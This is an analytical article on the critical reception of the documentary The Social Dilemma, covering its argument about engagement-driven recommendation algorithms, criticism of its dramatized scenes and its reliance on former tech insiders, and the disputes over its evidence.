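# Critical reception of The Social Dilemma: sensationalism, insider narratives and contested evidence

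## What the film claims and how it was received

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 American documentary, with acted scenes, about the harm that social media does to its users and to democracy. Jeff Orlowski (now Orlowski-Yang) directed it and wrote it with Davis Coombe and Vickie Curtis. The 94-minute film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020 and came out on Netflix on 9 September. Orlowski argues that Facebook, Google, Twitter and similar companies make money by holding people's attention, and that this business model, more than anyone's bad intentions, leads to addiction, unhappy teenagers, false beliefs and political hatred. Most reviewers liked the film. A smaller group of critics called it sensational and technologically determinist (inclined to treat technology as the main cause of social change), objected to its reliance on repentant industry insiders, found its remedies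 thin and disputed its evidence.

### From glaciers to phones

Orlowski had made his name with two climate films, *Chasing Ice* (2012), about changing glaciers, and *Chasing Coral* (2017), about changing reefs. In its festival programme note for *The Social Dilemma*, the Sundance Institute pitched the film as a cross between Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Matrix*.

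In Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*, an interview from the festival, Orlowski traces his change of subject to college friends who had begun to describe social media as an existential threat. This made no sense to him at first, but two years of conversations with people who had built the products convinced him. People he knew from Stanford, some of whom appear in the film, introduced him to more and more tech workers. He raised the money independently, turned down some that looked questionable to him, and kept final cut.

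Orlowski's climate films gave him a reputation and a template for The Social Dilemma. In the film's *FAQ*, the filmmakers write that they saw a "direct parallel" between the threats from fossil fuel companies and technology platforms. They credit the phrase "the climate change of culture" to Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and the film's main speaker. Orlowski explained the comparison to a Boston radio station in September 2020, in WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy*. When people began to extract fossil fuels, he said, they thought they had found something good for humanity. The damage came to light years later, and the industry had to choose between dealing with it and hiding it. Orlowski thinks the fossil fuel and technology industries both chose to hide the damage they caused.

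This parallel shapes much of the film. People cannot see a feed being ranked or the climate changing, and Orlowski told Science & Film that all three films try to "reveal the invisible". The parallel also places the blame on a source of income. A company funded by advertising cannot easily give up what the advertising depends on, however decent its staff are, and Orlowski told WBUR that the platforms would have to abandon that business model, by choice or under compulsion.

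### The causal argument

The film's argument starts with how Facebook and YouTube make money. They charge users nothing and sell advertisers space on screens that people are looking at. In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), Aza Raskin, who invented the infinite scroll (a page that never reaches a bottom), says that advertisers are the customers and users are "the thing being sold". This arrangement is commonly called the attention economy, a market in which companies compete for people's limited attention, usually to sell advertising.

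Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, finds that account too simple. He says the companies sell a slight, gradual change in what people do and think. This is a much stronger claim, since a company can hold someone's attention for an hour without changing their opinions. The film's later parts, on elections and extremism, depend on something like Lanier's claim.

Either way, the company needs to know its users. Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, says that businesses want to be certain their advertisements will work, which requires good predictions, and that good predictions require a lot of data. She calls this business surveillance capitalism, which means profiting from data about people's behaviour by predicting and influencing it. Jeff Seibert, formerly of Twitter, says that platforms record every action, down to how long a user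 looks at a particular image. Contrary to a common belief, Raskin says, Facebook has no interest in selling the data. He says it keeps the data and builds models that predict what people will do, and that whoever has the best model wins.

Companies put these predictions to use in recommendation algorithms, software that predicts what a user will respond to and chooses or orders what the user sees. Harris says that many companies give their algorithms three goals:

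- engagement, which covers whatever users do on a platform that can be counted, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and shares
- growth, which means getting people to come back and to bring their friends
- advertising revenue, as much of it as possible while the other two are going on

Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetization, remembers colleagues talking about giving Mark Zuckerberg dials so that he could ask for more users in Korea or slightly more ads.

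As Seibert explains it, engineers specify the outcome they want but not how to reach it. The computer learns which posts, in which order, make people stay longer, and gets slightly better at this every day. The film's whole argument depends on this step, because it allows for terrible results without anyone intending them. YouTube's software could recommend conspiracy videos because they keep viewers watching, even if no one at the company wants people to see them. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says that polarization is extremely efficient at keeping people watching.

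Designers also build some of the hooks by hand. Harris compares pulling down to refresh a feed to playing a slot machine, since the user never knows whether anything new will turn up. Seibert's example is the email announcing that a friend has tagged you in a photo. Why, he asks, does the email not contain the photo? (Because then you would have no reason to open the site.)

The interviewees then turn to the damage. Anna Lembke, who runs addiction medicine at Stanford's medical school, calls social media a drug, arguing that human contact releases dopamine and the platforms optimize contact. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt connects social media with a rise in self-harm and suicide among American girls. Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says Facebook recommended groups about Pizzagate to people who had never searched for it but seemed prone to conspiracy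 theories. Pizzagate was a baseless story about child trafficking at a Washington pizzeria, and a man eventually went to the restaurant with a gun.

The film also blames the personal feed for political harm. Two people with nearly the same friends see different things, stop sharing a common set of facts, and each conclude that the other side must be stupid. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, calls the result 2.7 billion *Truman Shows*, after the film about a man who does not know that his world is a television set. Asked what worries him most in the short run, Kendall answers "civil war", and Lanier thinks another twenty years on the present course could destroy civilization.

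Netflix also uses recommendation algorithms, an objection the filmmakers address in the FAQ of The Social Dilemma. They point out that Netflix's subscribers pay for the service themselves. Netflix earns the same from someone who watches ten hours a day as from someone who watches one hour a week, so its interests are closer to the viewer's. This answer suggests that the filmmakers consider algorithms most harmful when advertising funds them.

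### One notification

Orlowski and his co-writers center the sequence on a fictional teenager, Ben. His younger sister, Isla, smashes open a kitchen safe to get her phone, shattering the screen of Ben's phone in the process. Their mother offers to buy him a new screen if he goes a week without using the phone, and he accepts.

The scene then shifts to a control room inside the platform, where three men work on a hologram of Ben. They represent the algorithm, one for each of Harris's goals, and Machine Vision's *The Social Dilemma (AI manipulates Ben)* notes that one actor plays all three. Seeing that Ben has gone quiet, they switch to "resurrection mode". Tagged photos, invitations, current events and a message from Rebecca, a girl at his school, have failed to bring him back, so the men consult the records of 13,694 people in his region who behave just as he does. Political videos from a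 movement called the Extreme Center offer a 62.3 percent chance of long-term engagement, which they consider too low to lead with. Then one of them remembers Ben's former girlfriend, Ana, whose posts he all liked for months before he stopped. A notification about Ana and her "new friend" has a 92.3 percent chance of working.

They send it, Ben's phone vibrates, and he picks it up. "Let's get back to making money, boys," says the man in charge of advertising.

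The screenwriters invented the percentages, but the scene includes every step of the argument. The platform has recorded what Ben liked and when he stopped (data). It compares him with similar people to estimate his response to several messages (prediction), then chooses the one most likely to bring him back (engagement). Once he is back, it can auction his attention (advertising). Nothing suggests that the notification is untrue, and no advertiser asked for it. The platform can infer from Ben's clicks that he still cares about Ana.

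Once Ben is scrolling again, the men feed him Extreme Center videos, and he skips soccer practice to watch them. A weapons manufacturer buys a moment of his attention at auction for 4.35 cents. The men promote nearby rallies to him, and he goes to one that turns violent. The police seize him and his older sister Cassandra, who has no mobile phone and has come to fetch him. The Film Stage's *The Social Dilemma Explores the Psychological Effects of the Digital Age*, a lukewarm C+ review from Sundance, singled out the scenes about notifications as the film's most effective.

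### Interviews, a family and some charts

Ben's family is one of three kinds of support Orlowski offers for his case. The filmmakers explain in the FAQ of The Social Dilemma that their interviews kept leading them to a technical and nearly invisible force, and that actors let them dramatize it. Isla also represents the harm to mental health, Ben represents polarization, and the whole family at the dinner table represents the inability to talk to one another.

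Interviews fill most of the rest of the film. The credits on *The Film*, a page on The Social Dilemma's website, list 21 people, who fall roughly into these groups.

| Group | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Former insiders: people who once worked for or invested in the companies that the film criticizes | 11 | Tristan Harris, Guillaume Chaslot, Joe Toscano and Lynn Fox (Google); Tim Kendall, Sandy Parakilas, Justin Rosenstein and Roger McNamee (Facebook); Jeff Seibert and Alex Roetter (Twitter); Bailey Richardson (Instagram) |
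| Academics and university researchers | 5 | Shoshana Zuboff, Jonathan Haidt, Anna Lembke, Rashida Richardson, Renée DiResta |
| Campaigners | 3 | Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando (Center for Humane Technology), Cynthia Wong (formerly of Human Rights Watch) |
| Technologists known mainly for their books and ideas | 2 | Jaron Lanier, Cathy O'Neil |

These categories overlap. Harris counts here as a former insider, but he is just as much a campaigner, as president of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that wants companies to design their products around users' interests. The website names him and Fernando as two of the center's co-founders. It introduces Raskin by his old job at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, but SAG-AFTRA's *Tristan Harris*, a speaker's biography from the American actors' union, identifies Raskin as a co-founder too. Three of the 21 interviewees co-founded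 the same organization, and the filmmakers saw their parallel with fossil fuels while talking with Harris and the center.

Orlowski deliberately centred the film on former employees. He told WBUR that hearing engineers describe their code and executives explain the business gave the message "credibility and validation", but that it was hard to get such people on the record. Toscano says on camera that he spent about eight months going back and forth with lawyers before taking part.

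The film gives the least time to statistics and charts, of which Haidt's figures on teenage girls are the most prominent. Harris cites an MIT study for the claim that false news spreads six times faster than true news on Twitter, and a news clip reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,000 American adults that found political division at a 20-year high. The former insiders can describe advertising, data and algorithms from experience, but no one could have observed the causes of a generation's depression or of hatred between parties by working at a company like Facebook, so those claims depend more on the statistics.

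### Audience, awards and reviews

The team shot the film in 2018 and 2019. In March and April 2020, after Sundance, they added material on COVID-19, including rumours about it, which Netflix viewers saw but the Sundance audience had not.

Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with its quarterly letter to shareholders, reported that 38 million member households chose *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. Only *American Murder: The Family Next Door*, released the same quarter, ranked higher among Netflix's documentary features up to then. Netflix had about 195 million paid memberships, so roughly one account in five at least started the film.

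It is unknown how many households finished the film. Netflix had recently begun to count any household that watched for at least two minutes, according to Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020). The older rule counted only households that watched 70 percent of a film, and the new rule produced figures about 35 percent higher on average. If *The Social Dilemma* was typical, some 28 million households would have met the older standard, still a very large audience for a documentary.

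Television Academy's *The Social Dilemma* lists seven Emmy nominations in 2021 and two wins, for Orlowski, Coombe and Curtis's writing and for Coombe's editing. In November 2026, Rotten Tomatoes' *The Social Dilemma* showed 84 percent of 67 reviews as favourable. IMDb gives the film's Metacritic average as 78 out of 100 from nine reviews.

Several reviewers valued the film for explaining something they had found hard to grasp. Leslie Felperin of the *Hollywood Reporter*, in an extract on IMDb, praised its "precision and intelligence" and found it free of "moral panic-mongering" (a moral panic is public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence, about a supposed threat to society). Scientific American's *Big Tech, Out-of-Control Capitalism and the End of Civilization* describes its columnist expecting old news and being gripped instead. Dennis Harvey of *Variety* thought the acted scenes made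 a dense subject more accessible, and Brad Newsome of the *Sydney Morning Herald*, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, called the mixture of documentary and drama "imaginative and effective" in showing how algorithms work.

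## Dramatized scenes, technological determinism and moral panic

### Three men at the controls

Hostile critics first attacked the control-room scenes. In the film's opening minutes, Lynn Fox says there is "no one bad guy", and Jeff Seibert says he deeply believes nobody intended the consequences. Then Vincent Kartheiser, known to many viewers as an unpleasant young executive in *Mad Men*, plays three men who scheme to get a teenager back on his phone. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, thought this was perhaps the worst decision in the film. In *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, she points out that while the experts explain that software can do terrible things without ill will and does not choose as people do, the screen shows three guys discussing whether to nudge the boy. She suspected that some viewers would not realize the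 men represented software.

Robin Mansell of the London School of Economics, who studies digital platforms, took the characters who personify the algorithm for "three male platform employees" and objected that no company has a person watching each user in real time. Her review appeared in a set by Preston, Mansell and colleagues (2020), *The Social Dilemma, by Jeff Orlowski, Netflix, 2020*. If a specialist read the scenes that way, many Netflix subscribers presumably did too.

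The script encourages the mistake. Just after the men win Ben back, the one in charge of growth asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, and both say no. A ranking program cannot consider that question, let alone dismiss it. The interviewees accuse the software of indifference, but this exchange makes it seem callous.

Some journalists thought the result looked like a conspiracy theory. The technology writer Casey Newton respected the work of Harris and DiResta, but in *What Social Dilemma misunderstands* (2020) he called the control-room characters a "fictional trio of sociopaths" and the film "ridiculous". Elsewhere he compared the film's worldview to right-wing theories in which a cabal secretly manipulates every event. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* could imagine a follower of QAnon, the belief that a secret ring of child abusers holds power, swapping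 that cabal for one in California.

Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, put both remarks to Harris in *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, an interview published on 7 October 2020. Harris said the remarks misrepresented the film, which he said has no group of insiders "mustache twirling all the way home to the bank" and describes platforms that their makers no longer control. Kantrowitz replied that viewers see three guys working out how to manipulate someone.

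Harris then defended the substance of the scenes. He said that growth, engagement and advertising are real goals, and that Facebook really had a growth team. An early Facebook insider had told him that users left to themselves settled at around 150 friends. The growth team wanted more, so it built a feature that suggested the friends most likely to keep the user coming back. Harris conceded that the objection to the acting was "a fair critique", but said that he was a subject of the film, not its director, and that the script was supposed to show "amoral algorithms".

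His example shows people's role more accurately than the scene does, because employees chose the goal and software picked the friends. Not everyone in the film denies intent. In an archive clip, Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, says that he and other founders consciously understood they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, "and we did it anyway". Parker, who admits to hooking users, and Seibert, who denies that anyone wanted the results, could both be right, but the control-room scene doesn't show how.

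Software is hard to show on screen, and even Eugenia Siapera, who attacks the film's politics in the reviews by Preston and colleagues, finds the mixture of interviews and drama very effective. Still, the filmmakers could have tried to "reveal the invisible" without smirking characters or such a fast plot. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, complains in *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* that an ordinary teenager seems to become an extremist and get himself arrested within a week or two. He compares the family scenes to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s scare film about cannabis. His wider complaint is that Orlowski plays on viewers' emotions to change their beliefs, which is what the film accuses the platforms of doing.

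### "Checkmate on humanity"

One edit gives that complaint firmer support. In a presentation at the Center for Humane Technology, Harris tells his audience that everyone has been waiting for technology to overtake human strengths, take our jobs and become smarter than we are, but that a much earlier moment went unnoticed, when it began to overwhelm human weaknesses. A fairly crude program can discover that a physicist will click on an insult, though only an extremely good one could out-think the physicist. Harris places this earlier moment at the root of addiction, polarization, radicalization and other problems, and concludes that "this is checkmate on humanity."

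In the original talk, the line followed a different passage. Harris told Kantrowitz that he had been speaking about deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images or recordings of things that never happened. He argued that people decide whom to trust from small cues, such as a facial expression, a Stanford shirt or a Twitter follower count. The checkmate he described comes once machines can fake all of these and nobody can tell what came from a human being.

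Asked whether he was upset about the change, Harris said that films have to compress and that the editors probably saw the line as an extension of the same argument, in which technology keeps overriding one weakness after another. When Kantrowitz pressed him, he conceded that the film might not have presented this clearly. Raicu called the edit "simply misleading".

Raicu has the stronger argument, because the edit took Harris's most extreme conclusion and applied it to a technology for which he had weaker grounds. Harris did say the words and stands by the broader claim, so the editors did not invent an opinion for him. But checkmate means that no moves are left, which fits a world where nobody can trust any evidence but not a feed that exploits weaknesses. Aza Raskin gives a much milder picture of such a feed in the film itself. According to the Scraps from the Loft transcript, he compares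 the platforms to a tilted floor: you are always free to walk uphill, but fewer people do.

### Facebook answers, and points at Netflix

Facebook also accused the film of sensationalism. Its rebuttal, which The National Interest covered on 5 October in *Facebook Strikes Back Against Netflix's 'The Social Dilemma'* (2020), addresses addiction, advertising, algorithms, data, polarization, elections and misinformation. Several of its seven points list things the company had done since 2016, such as hiring fact-checkers and removing fake networks.

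In its section on addiction, Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* reports that the company changed its feed in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions" over things like viral videos, and that people then spent 50 million fewer hours a day on the site. This counts against the crudest version of the film's argument, in which a platform never accepts any loss of user time. But spread over the 2.7 billion users Roger McNamee speaks of, the reduction is only about a minute a day each (somewhat more in 2018, when there were fewer users). Time is also only one kind of engagement, and a company can accept less video viewing while still ranking posts by the comments they attract.

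On advertising, Facebook insists that it does not sell anyone's information. Raskin says the same thing in the film.

Facebook observes that dating apps, Amazon and Uber all use algorithms, and that Netflix uses them to decide who should see *The Social Dilemma*. Masnick had already raised this, recalling that Netflix once offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its recommendations. He thought it telling that the film never mentions the company. He first wrote that Netflix had funded the film, then added a correction. Kantrowitz noticed that when the film ended, Netflix began playing something else before viewers could write down the address of the film's website.

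The filmmakers' answer about flat subscriptions holds for any given month, but someone who stops watching has little reason to keep paying, so Netflix also needs people to come back. Harris undercut the answer further when Kantrowitz asked him about it. He said a friend on Facebook's growth team had once told him that the company's biggest competitor was probably YouTube, not another social network, because the two were competing for people's time. Harris said it doesn't matter whether it is Netflix or YouTube, since everyone is competing in "a finite attention economy". If he is right, a subscription weakens the incentive to hold people's attention but does not remove it.

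The objection shows at most that the film had an awkward distributor, not that its account of Facebook is false. One of Masnick's readers pointed out in the comments that recommending titles from a limited catalogue is very different from influencing someone's daily conversations and news. That seems a better defence than the one in the FAQ, although it shifts the emphasis from how a company is paid to what its software selects.

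### One cause or many

Facebook's other main complaint was that the film makes social media "a convenient scapegoat" for complicated problems. Socialists agreed. In Tribune's *The Social Delusion*, the technology critic Paris Marx argues that Silicon Valley spent decades promising that technology would improve society, and that its repentant veterans have kept the theory and reversed the sign. Society has got worse, so technology must have made it worse. Marx's case against this determinism goes roughly as follows:

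1. If data collection and recommendation algorithms cause the harms in the film, the harms should appear only on platforms that use them.
2. They appear elsewhere too. WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service that does not rank what people see, has spread false stories in Brazil and India. Several notorious far-right attackers picked up their ideas on smaller sites such as 4chan and Stormfront.
3. Other causes are available, including extreme income inequality, governments that ignore most voters, and the loss of public spaces.
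4. So social media is not the determining factor, and better platforms would not solve the problem.

The word "only" makes the first premise too strong, because a recommendation algorithm could make extremism much more common without being necessary for it. Marx takes the counterexamples from Adi Robertson of *The Verge*, who also notes, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma*, that QAnon began on 4chan and 8chan but spread through Facebook's group recommendations and similar tools.

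WhatsApp is a harder case because no algorithm there chooses which stories people see. When Kantrowitz brought it up, Harris replied that Facebook's advertising pays for WhatsApp and that the app exploits the same weaknesses, for instance by telling senders when someone has read their message, which makes the reader feel guilty about not answering. This might explain why people keep opening the app, but not why they forward false stories. Kantrowitz suspected that the buttons for sharing and retweeting do more harm than ranking does, and Harris said only that he had always thought of them as part of the same system.

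Marx's alternative causes also need evidence. In the film, Joe Toscano lists Germany, Spain, France, Brazil and Australia as countries that are "imploding" and asks what they have in common, implying that the answer is social media. Siapera suggests neoliberal capitalism, austerity and inequality instead. But these countries have many things in common, so pointing to a shared factor supports her answer no better than his. Aabid Firdausi, writing for Developing Economics, accuses the film of confusing correlation with causation, but then attributes the far right's appeal to insecure work and weakened unions without testing whether they caused it.

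Orlowski did include other causes in the film. Justin Rosenstein says that polarization exists "in spades" on cable television, which also sells its viewers' attention. Near the end, he complains about an economy in which trees and whales are worth more dead than alive. Scientific American's columnist took this to mean that capitalism was the ultimate cause, and Econlib's *The Anti-Capitalist Dilemma* (2020) attacked the film for that message. Marx also noticed the message, but thought it came too late to matter, after more than an hour about data and algorithms.

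Kantrowitz asked Harris several times how much he blames social media. Harris spoke of "multiple overlapping crises", among them inequality, opioid addiction and the long decline of community life, which he thinks the platforms have made worse. He gave social media a larger role in conspiracy thinking, calling it "a dominant force" over the previous five years. His best evidence was leaked Facebook research, which found that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64 percent of the occasions on which people joined extremist groups. Because this figure covers only how people found the groups, and not how many would have looked for them anyway or what they believed beforehand, it supports a large role for Facebook without showing a dominant one.

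Harris's position in the interview is reasonable, but it differs slightly from his position in the film. While rehearsing his talk in the film, he asks whether something beneath all the scandals is causing them all at once, and says that the problem has to do with "one source". Harris told Kantrowitz that he did not think the film ever blamed social media for everything, but a viewer who remembers that scene could understandably think it did.

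### Puppets

Another complaint is that the film makes its viewers out to be helpless. This is separate from the charge of technological determinism, because it concerns what one person can do about a phone rather than what drives society. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Robby Soave wrote in January 2021 that the film treats nearly everyone as "helpless puppets" of Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. He thought the former employees had an inflated idea of their own inventions, which supposedly no human brain could resist. Someone could accept one complaint and reject the other. A Marxist, for example, may well think that individuals have little power but deny that software is the reason.

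Marx and Soave do share a suspicion that the insiders believe their old employers' advertising. Marx cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that talk of mind control rests on what Facebook and Google tell advertisers and not on scientific findings. Antonio García Martínez, who worked on advertising at Facebook, mocked Shoshana Zuboff for describing a world of certainty, when people in his trade build models that deal in probabilities. But Pixel Envy points out that Zuboff says the companies *sell* certainty, which is a description of the pitch. Whether they deliver it is another matter, and the blog cites a study in which behavioural targeting barely raised publishers' advertising revenue. If targeting often fails to sell a pair of shoes, a 92.3 percent chance of retrieving Ben looks optimistic. (Though getting someone to look at a phone is a good deal easier than getting him to buy something.)

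The interviewees offer their own habits as evidence. Tim Kendall could not keep his phone out of the bedroom, and Raskin had to write software to stop himself reading Reddit. Seibert says he knows how the tricks work and still loses 20 minutes at a time. These stories describe familiar bad habits and fall far short of supporting Jaron Lanier's claim that the companies change who people are.

Harris told Kantrowitz that responsibility belongs to whoever has more power over a choice, which for him usually means the people who design the options. In his account, users win back "one micro degree of free will" each time they notice a technique being used on them. His own experience complicates this account, since he noticed these techniques years before almost anyone else and still calls himself addicted to email. Mansell sees the whole film as contradicting itself, because it tells viewers that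 the platforms have destroyed their capacity to resist and then asks them to resist. Raskin's image of a tilted floor would have avoided this contradiction, since people on a slope can still walk uphill and can also demand that someone level it.

### Bicycles

Soave also called the film "pure moral panic from start to finish". The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term with his study of youth hooliganism in post-war Britain. *Social media and moral panics* (Walsh, 2020) summarizes Cohen's account, in which respectable people blame a society's troubles on "folk devils", outsiders who serve as a visible warning of what not to be. The three men in the control room of *The Social Dilemma* fit this description rather well, but the interviews fit it badly because the interviewees insist that there is no bad guy.

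The critics' favourite example is Harris's joke that "no one got upset when bicycles showed up", and that nobody accused them of pulling people away from their children or ruining democracy. The claim is wrong. Marx writes that bicycles met a backlash in the nineteenth century because of the freedom they gave women. The historian of technology Zachary Loeb, in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, adds that some people did worry about what bicycles meant for democracy, and wonders why nobody hired a graduate student to catch the mistake.

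Harris's mistake about the bicycle doesn't undermine the distinction he used it to illustrate. He says a tool waits until someone uses it, whereas social media has goals of its own and pursues them by working on the user's psychology. A bicycle sends no notifications, so it still fits his description of a tool. But because the Victorians were alarmed by bicycles, Harris can't support his distinction by claiming that people stay calm about mere tools and fear only something worse. Public alarm is therefore a poor guide to whether a technology is dangerous, and this applies equally to the alarm about Facebook.

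Social Media Collective's *More than tools* criticizes the distinction. Manipulating people means diverting them from what they would otherwise have done, but it doubts that users come to Facebook with a complete set of desires to interfere with. It borrows an example from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that holding a gun makes someone a different person, so a shooting is the act of the person and the gun together. Applied to social media, this argument makes users partly responsible. It also makes "manipulation" hard to identify, which is a serious drawback, because Ben's notification about Ana looks like a clear enough case.

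Masnick draws the strongest conclusion from history, writing in Techdirt that nearly every new technology or entertainment, including the waltz, chess and the telephone, has set off a panic, and that almost none of the fears proved accurate. Siapera gives a similar list, from Socrates's worries about writing to fears about television and video games. A cartoon by Pessimist's Archive, *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021), based on work by the psychologist Amy Orben, shows this pattern as a row of imaginary research papers. One examines whether novels corrupt children, and a later one finds that they don't, but by then the concern has shifted to films.

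Such a record is a good reason to demand evidence before believing the next alarm, but it cannot show that the next alarm is false. Even in the cartoon, it takes a study to clear the novels. The list is also a biased sample, because people tend to call an alarm a panic only after it has turned out to be mistaken. People don't call the warnings about cigarettes a moral panic, for example, and one of Masnick's readers brought up cigarettes in reply.

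The film briefly includes this argument. At a conference in Chicago, a man tells Harris that people said the same about newspapers, the printing press and television, and that this is just "the latest new level". Harris replies that something is distinctly new. Randima Fernando's reason is that computers have become about a trillion times more powerful since the 1960s, while human brains have not changed at all. But a trillionfold gain in processing power does not mean a trillionfold gain in persuasion, and Fernando gives no measure of how much more persuasive the software has become. Only research on users can settle whether it has made people unhappier or more hostile.

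Richard Seymour, another critic on the left, uses the term "moral panic" without dismissing the film. He writes in Jacobin's *No, Social Media Isn’t Destroying Civilization* that a panic usually starts from something real and distorts it. He thinks that the industry deserves all the criticism it gets, but that talk of machines overpowering human nature distorts the problem, because the power belongs to capital. Seymour saw evidence of panic in the gap between the danger and the proposed remedies. Lanier fears for civilization, while the film's proposals include a tax on data and no devices before bedtime.

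## Former insiders as witnesses, the voices left out and the remedies offered

### What a job at Facebook teaches

Former insiders, who make up just over half of the film's interviewees, can report which metrics a team had to raise, what it tried and who objected. Harris gave Kantrowitz an example from the film. Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former head of growth, describes the goal of connecting each new user to seven friends within ten days. In Harris's retelling, Facebook then had the user for life. An outsider would have struggled to discover that target, but a colleague or an old memo could confirm it.

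Nobody learns why teenage depression rose by working in growth or advertising. An engineer can see whether a new feature gets more clicks, but not how its users feel two years later, let alone what the country would be like without Facebook. Tim Kendall's years in monetization give him no special authority on the risk of civil war, which he names as his main short-term worry.

Harris half accepts this. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, his suggestion is to "zoom out and blur your eyes" to see where the incentives lead, rather than argue over exactly how addictive TikTok is for one group in one month. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, and insiders do know about incentives, but testing it takes the kind of measurement Harris wanted to skip.

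He is also careless with some of his numbers. He told Kantrowitz that YouTube had recommended conspiracy videos by Alex Jones and his site InfoWars 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of the *Washington Post*, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Fox News. He was comparing recommendations, which people may never click on, with actual visits.

Testimony also goes out of date. Facebook complained that the interviewees had left years ago. Harris told Wiblin that the team had filmed many of the interviews years earlier and that YouTube had since reduced its polarizing effects. The former insiders are therefore better witnesses to how the platforms grew than to how they worked in September 2020.

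### The prodigal tech bro

Maria Farrell, an Irish technology writer, objected to this kind of insider witness six months before the film reached Netflix. Her essay in The Conversationalist (2020) retells the parable of the prodigal son, who wastes his inheritance, ends up starving in a pigsty and goes home to beg for a servant's job, but his father throws him a party. Farrell's "prodigal tech bro" is welcomed back without having suffered first. He leaves a well-paid job at a company that turned out to be harmful and moves straight on to opinion pieces, TED talks and think-tank money.

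Farrell thinks this rewards the wrong behaviour, since anyone can take the money first and repent later, and that it uses up attention that could go to activists who never needed converting. She names several, including Nighat Dad, who defends online privacy and free expression in Pakistan, and Bianca Wylie, who helped slow a plan by Google's parent company for a "smart" district in Toronto. She also worries that the convert narrows the debate, because he wants to restore the founders' good intentions and leave the structure of the industry alone.

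She wishes the individuals well and says she is thrilled that Harris runs his center. She was blunter after the film came out, accusing it in *Story ate the world. I’m biting back* (2020) of putting "the privileged people who made the mess" at the centre of the conversation about cleaning it up.

The insiders' evidence could still be true, since someone whom the public forgave too easily can still remember how the growth team worked. Rewarding former insiders can also encourage others to speak, because employees who expect years of disgrace have a good reason to keep quiet. Joe Toscano already needed eight months of talks with lawyers. Farrell is more convincing about attention, which is limited in a 94-minute film.

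### Fools, liars and others

Loeb argues that nobody should trust the regretful insiders, who repeatedly tell the camera that they meant well. In his view, either they truly did not see the possible harms and are fools, or they saw the harms, carried on and now pretend otherwise, which makes them liars.

These two options don't cover everyone. Sean Parker says he understood what Facebook was doing to people and did it anyway, so he neither missed the problem nor hides that he saw it. Harris noticed a problem while at Google and tried to start a debate about it among his colleagues, though he also stayed for a while, which Loeb could fairly hold against him. Others may have expected some harm but badly misjudged how much. Or they may have built one innocent-looking part, as Justin Rosenstein did with the Like button, and had no control over how other teams later used it.

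If the insiders were foolish not to see where their products would lead, that is a reason to doubt their predictions and remedies, but not their memory of a meeting. Loeb nearly says this when he compares them to reformed arsonists, who know a lot about setting fires. His dilemma doesn't discredit their testimony, but he can still argue that the people who caused the problems shouldn't be trusted to fix them.

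### Missing from the cast

Pranav Malhotra makes the case about attention in more detail. In Portside's *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech*, he names three scholars whom Orlowski could have interviewed:

- Safiya Noble had shown in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that Google answered searches for "black girls" with pornography, and that search rankings can reproduce racism.
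- Sarah T. Roberts had documented in *Behind the Screen* (2019) the hidden, often badly paid workers who review violent and abusive posts for the platforms.
- Siva Vaidhyanathan had argued in *Antisocial Media* (2018) that Facebook's enormous scale and its preference for emotional content damage democratic debate.

Vaidhyanathan, who had never worked at Facebook, made much of the same argument two years before the film. Including Noble and Roberts would have changed the film's argument. Noble's work raises the question of who suffers most from a ranking, which a film about one suburban family hardly touches, and Roberts's work on moderators complicates the picture of software running by itself. Malhotra adds that black women had warned about online abuse for years, and that companies with more diverse workforces might have been less surprised by it.

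The film does include five academics and university researchers, and one of them, Zuboff, supplies its central concept. The shortage of activists is more serious, because only one of the three campaigners in the cast, Cynthia Wong, comes from outside Harris's organization. An actor plays the teenager whom social media makes miserable.

Orlowski also left out Nir Eyal, a technologist who disagreed with him. Eyal wrote *Hooked* (2014), a guide to building habit-forming products, and later *Indistractable*, a guide to resisting them. In *Review of The Social Dilemma*, on his blog Nir and Far, he says that he gave the filmmakers a three-hour interview in August 2018 and that they used none of it because it "didn't fit the predetermined narrative". Documentary makers often discard interviews, and Eyal has a rival method to sell, so his explanation may be wrong. But his absence should affect how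 viewers weigh the other interviews, since the former insiders' apparent agreement is partly a result of Orlowski choosing people with regrets. Antonio García Martínez, who mocked Zuboff's claims, could have given viewers a different impression of what Facebook's veterans think.

The filmmakers defend their choice of witnesses in the FAQ for The Social Dilemma. They wanted to present the causes of the problem "as told by the people who contributed to its creation", but they agree that these people cannot be relied on to solve it. They promised that the outreach campaign that accompanied the film would "pass the mic" to activists, organizations and survivors. Harris acknowledged to Kantrowitz that many researchers, especially women of colour, had long been warning about the problem. He thought the film was "rhetorically powerful" because insiders were now giving the same warning.

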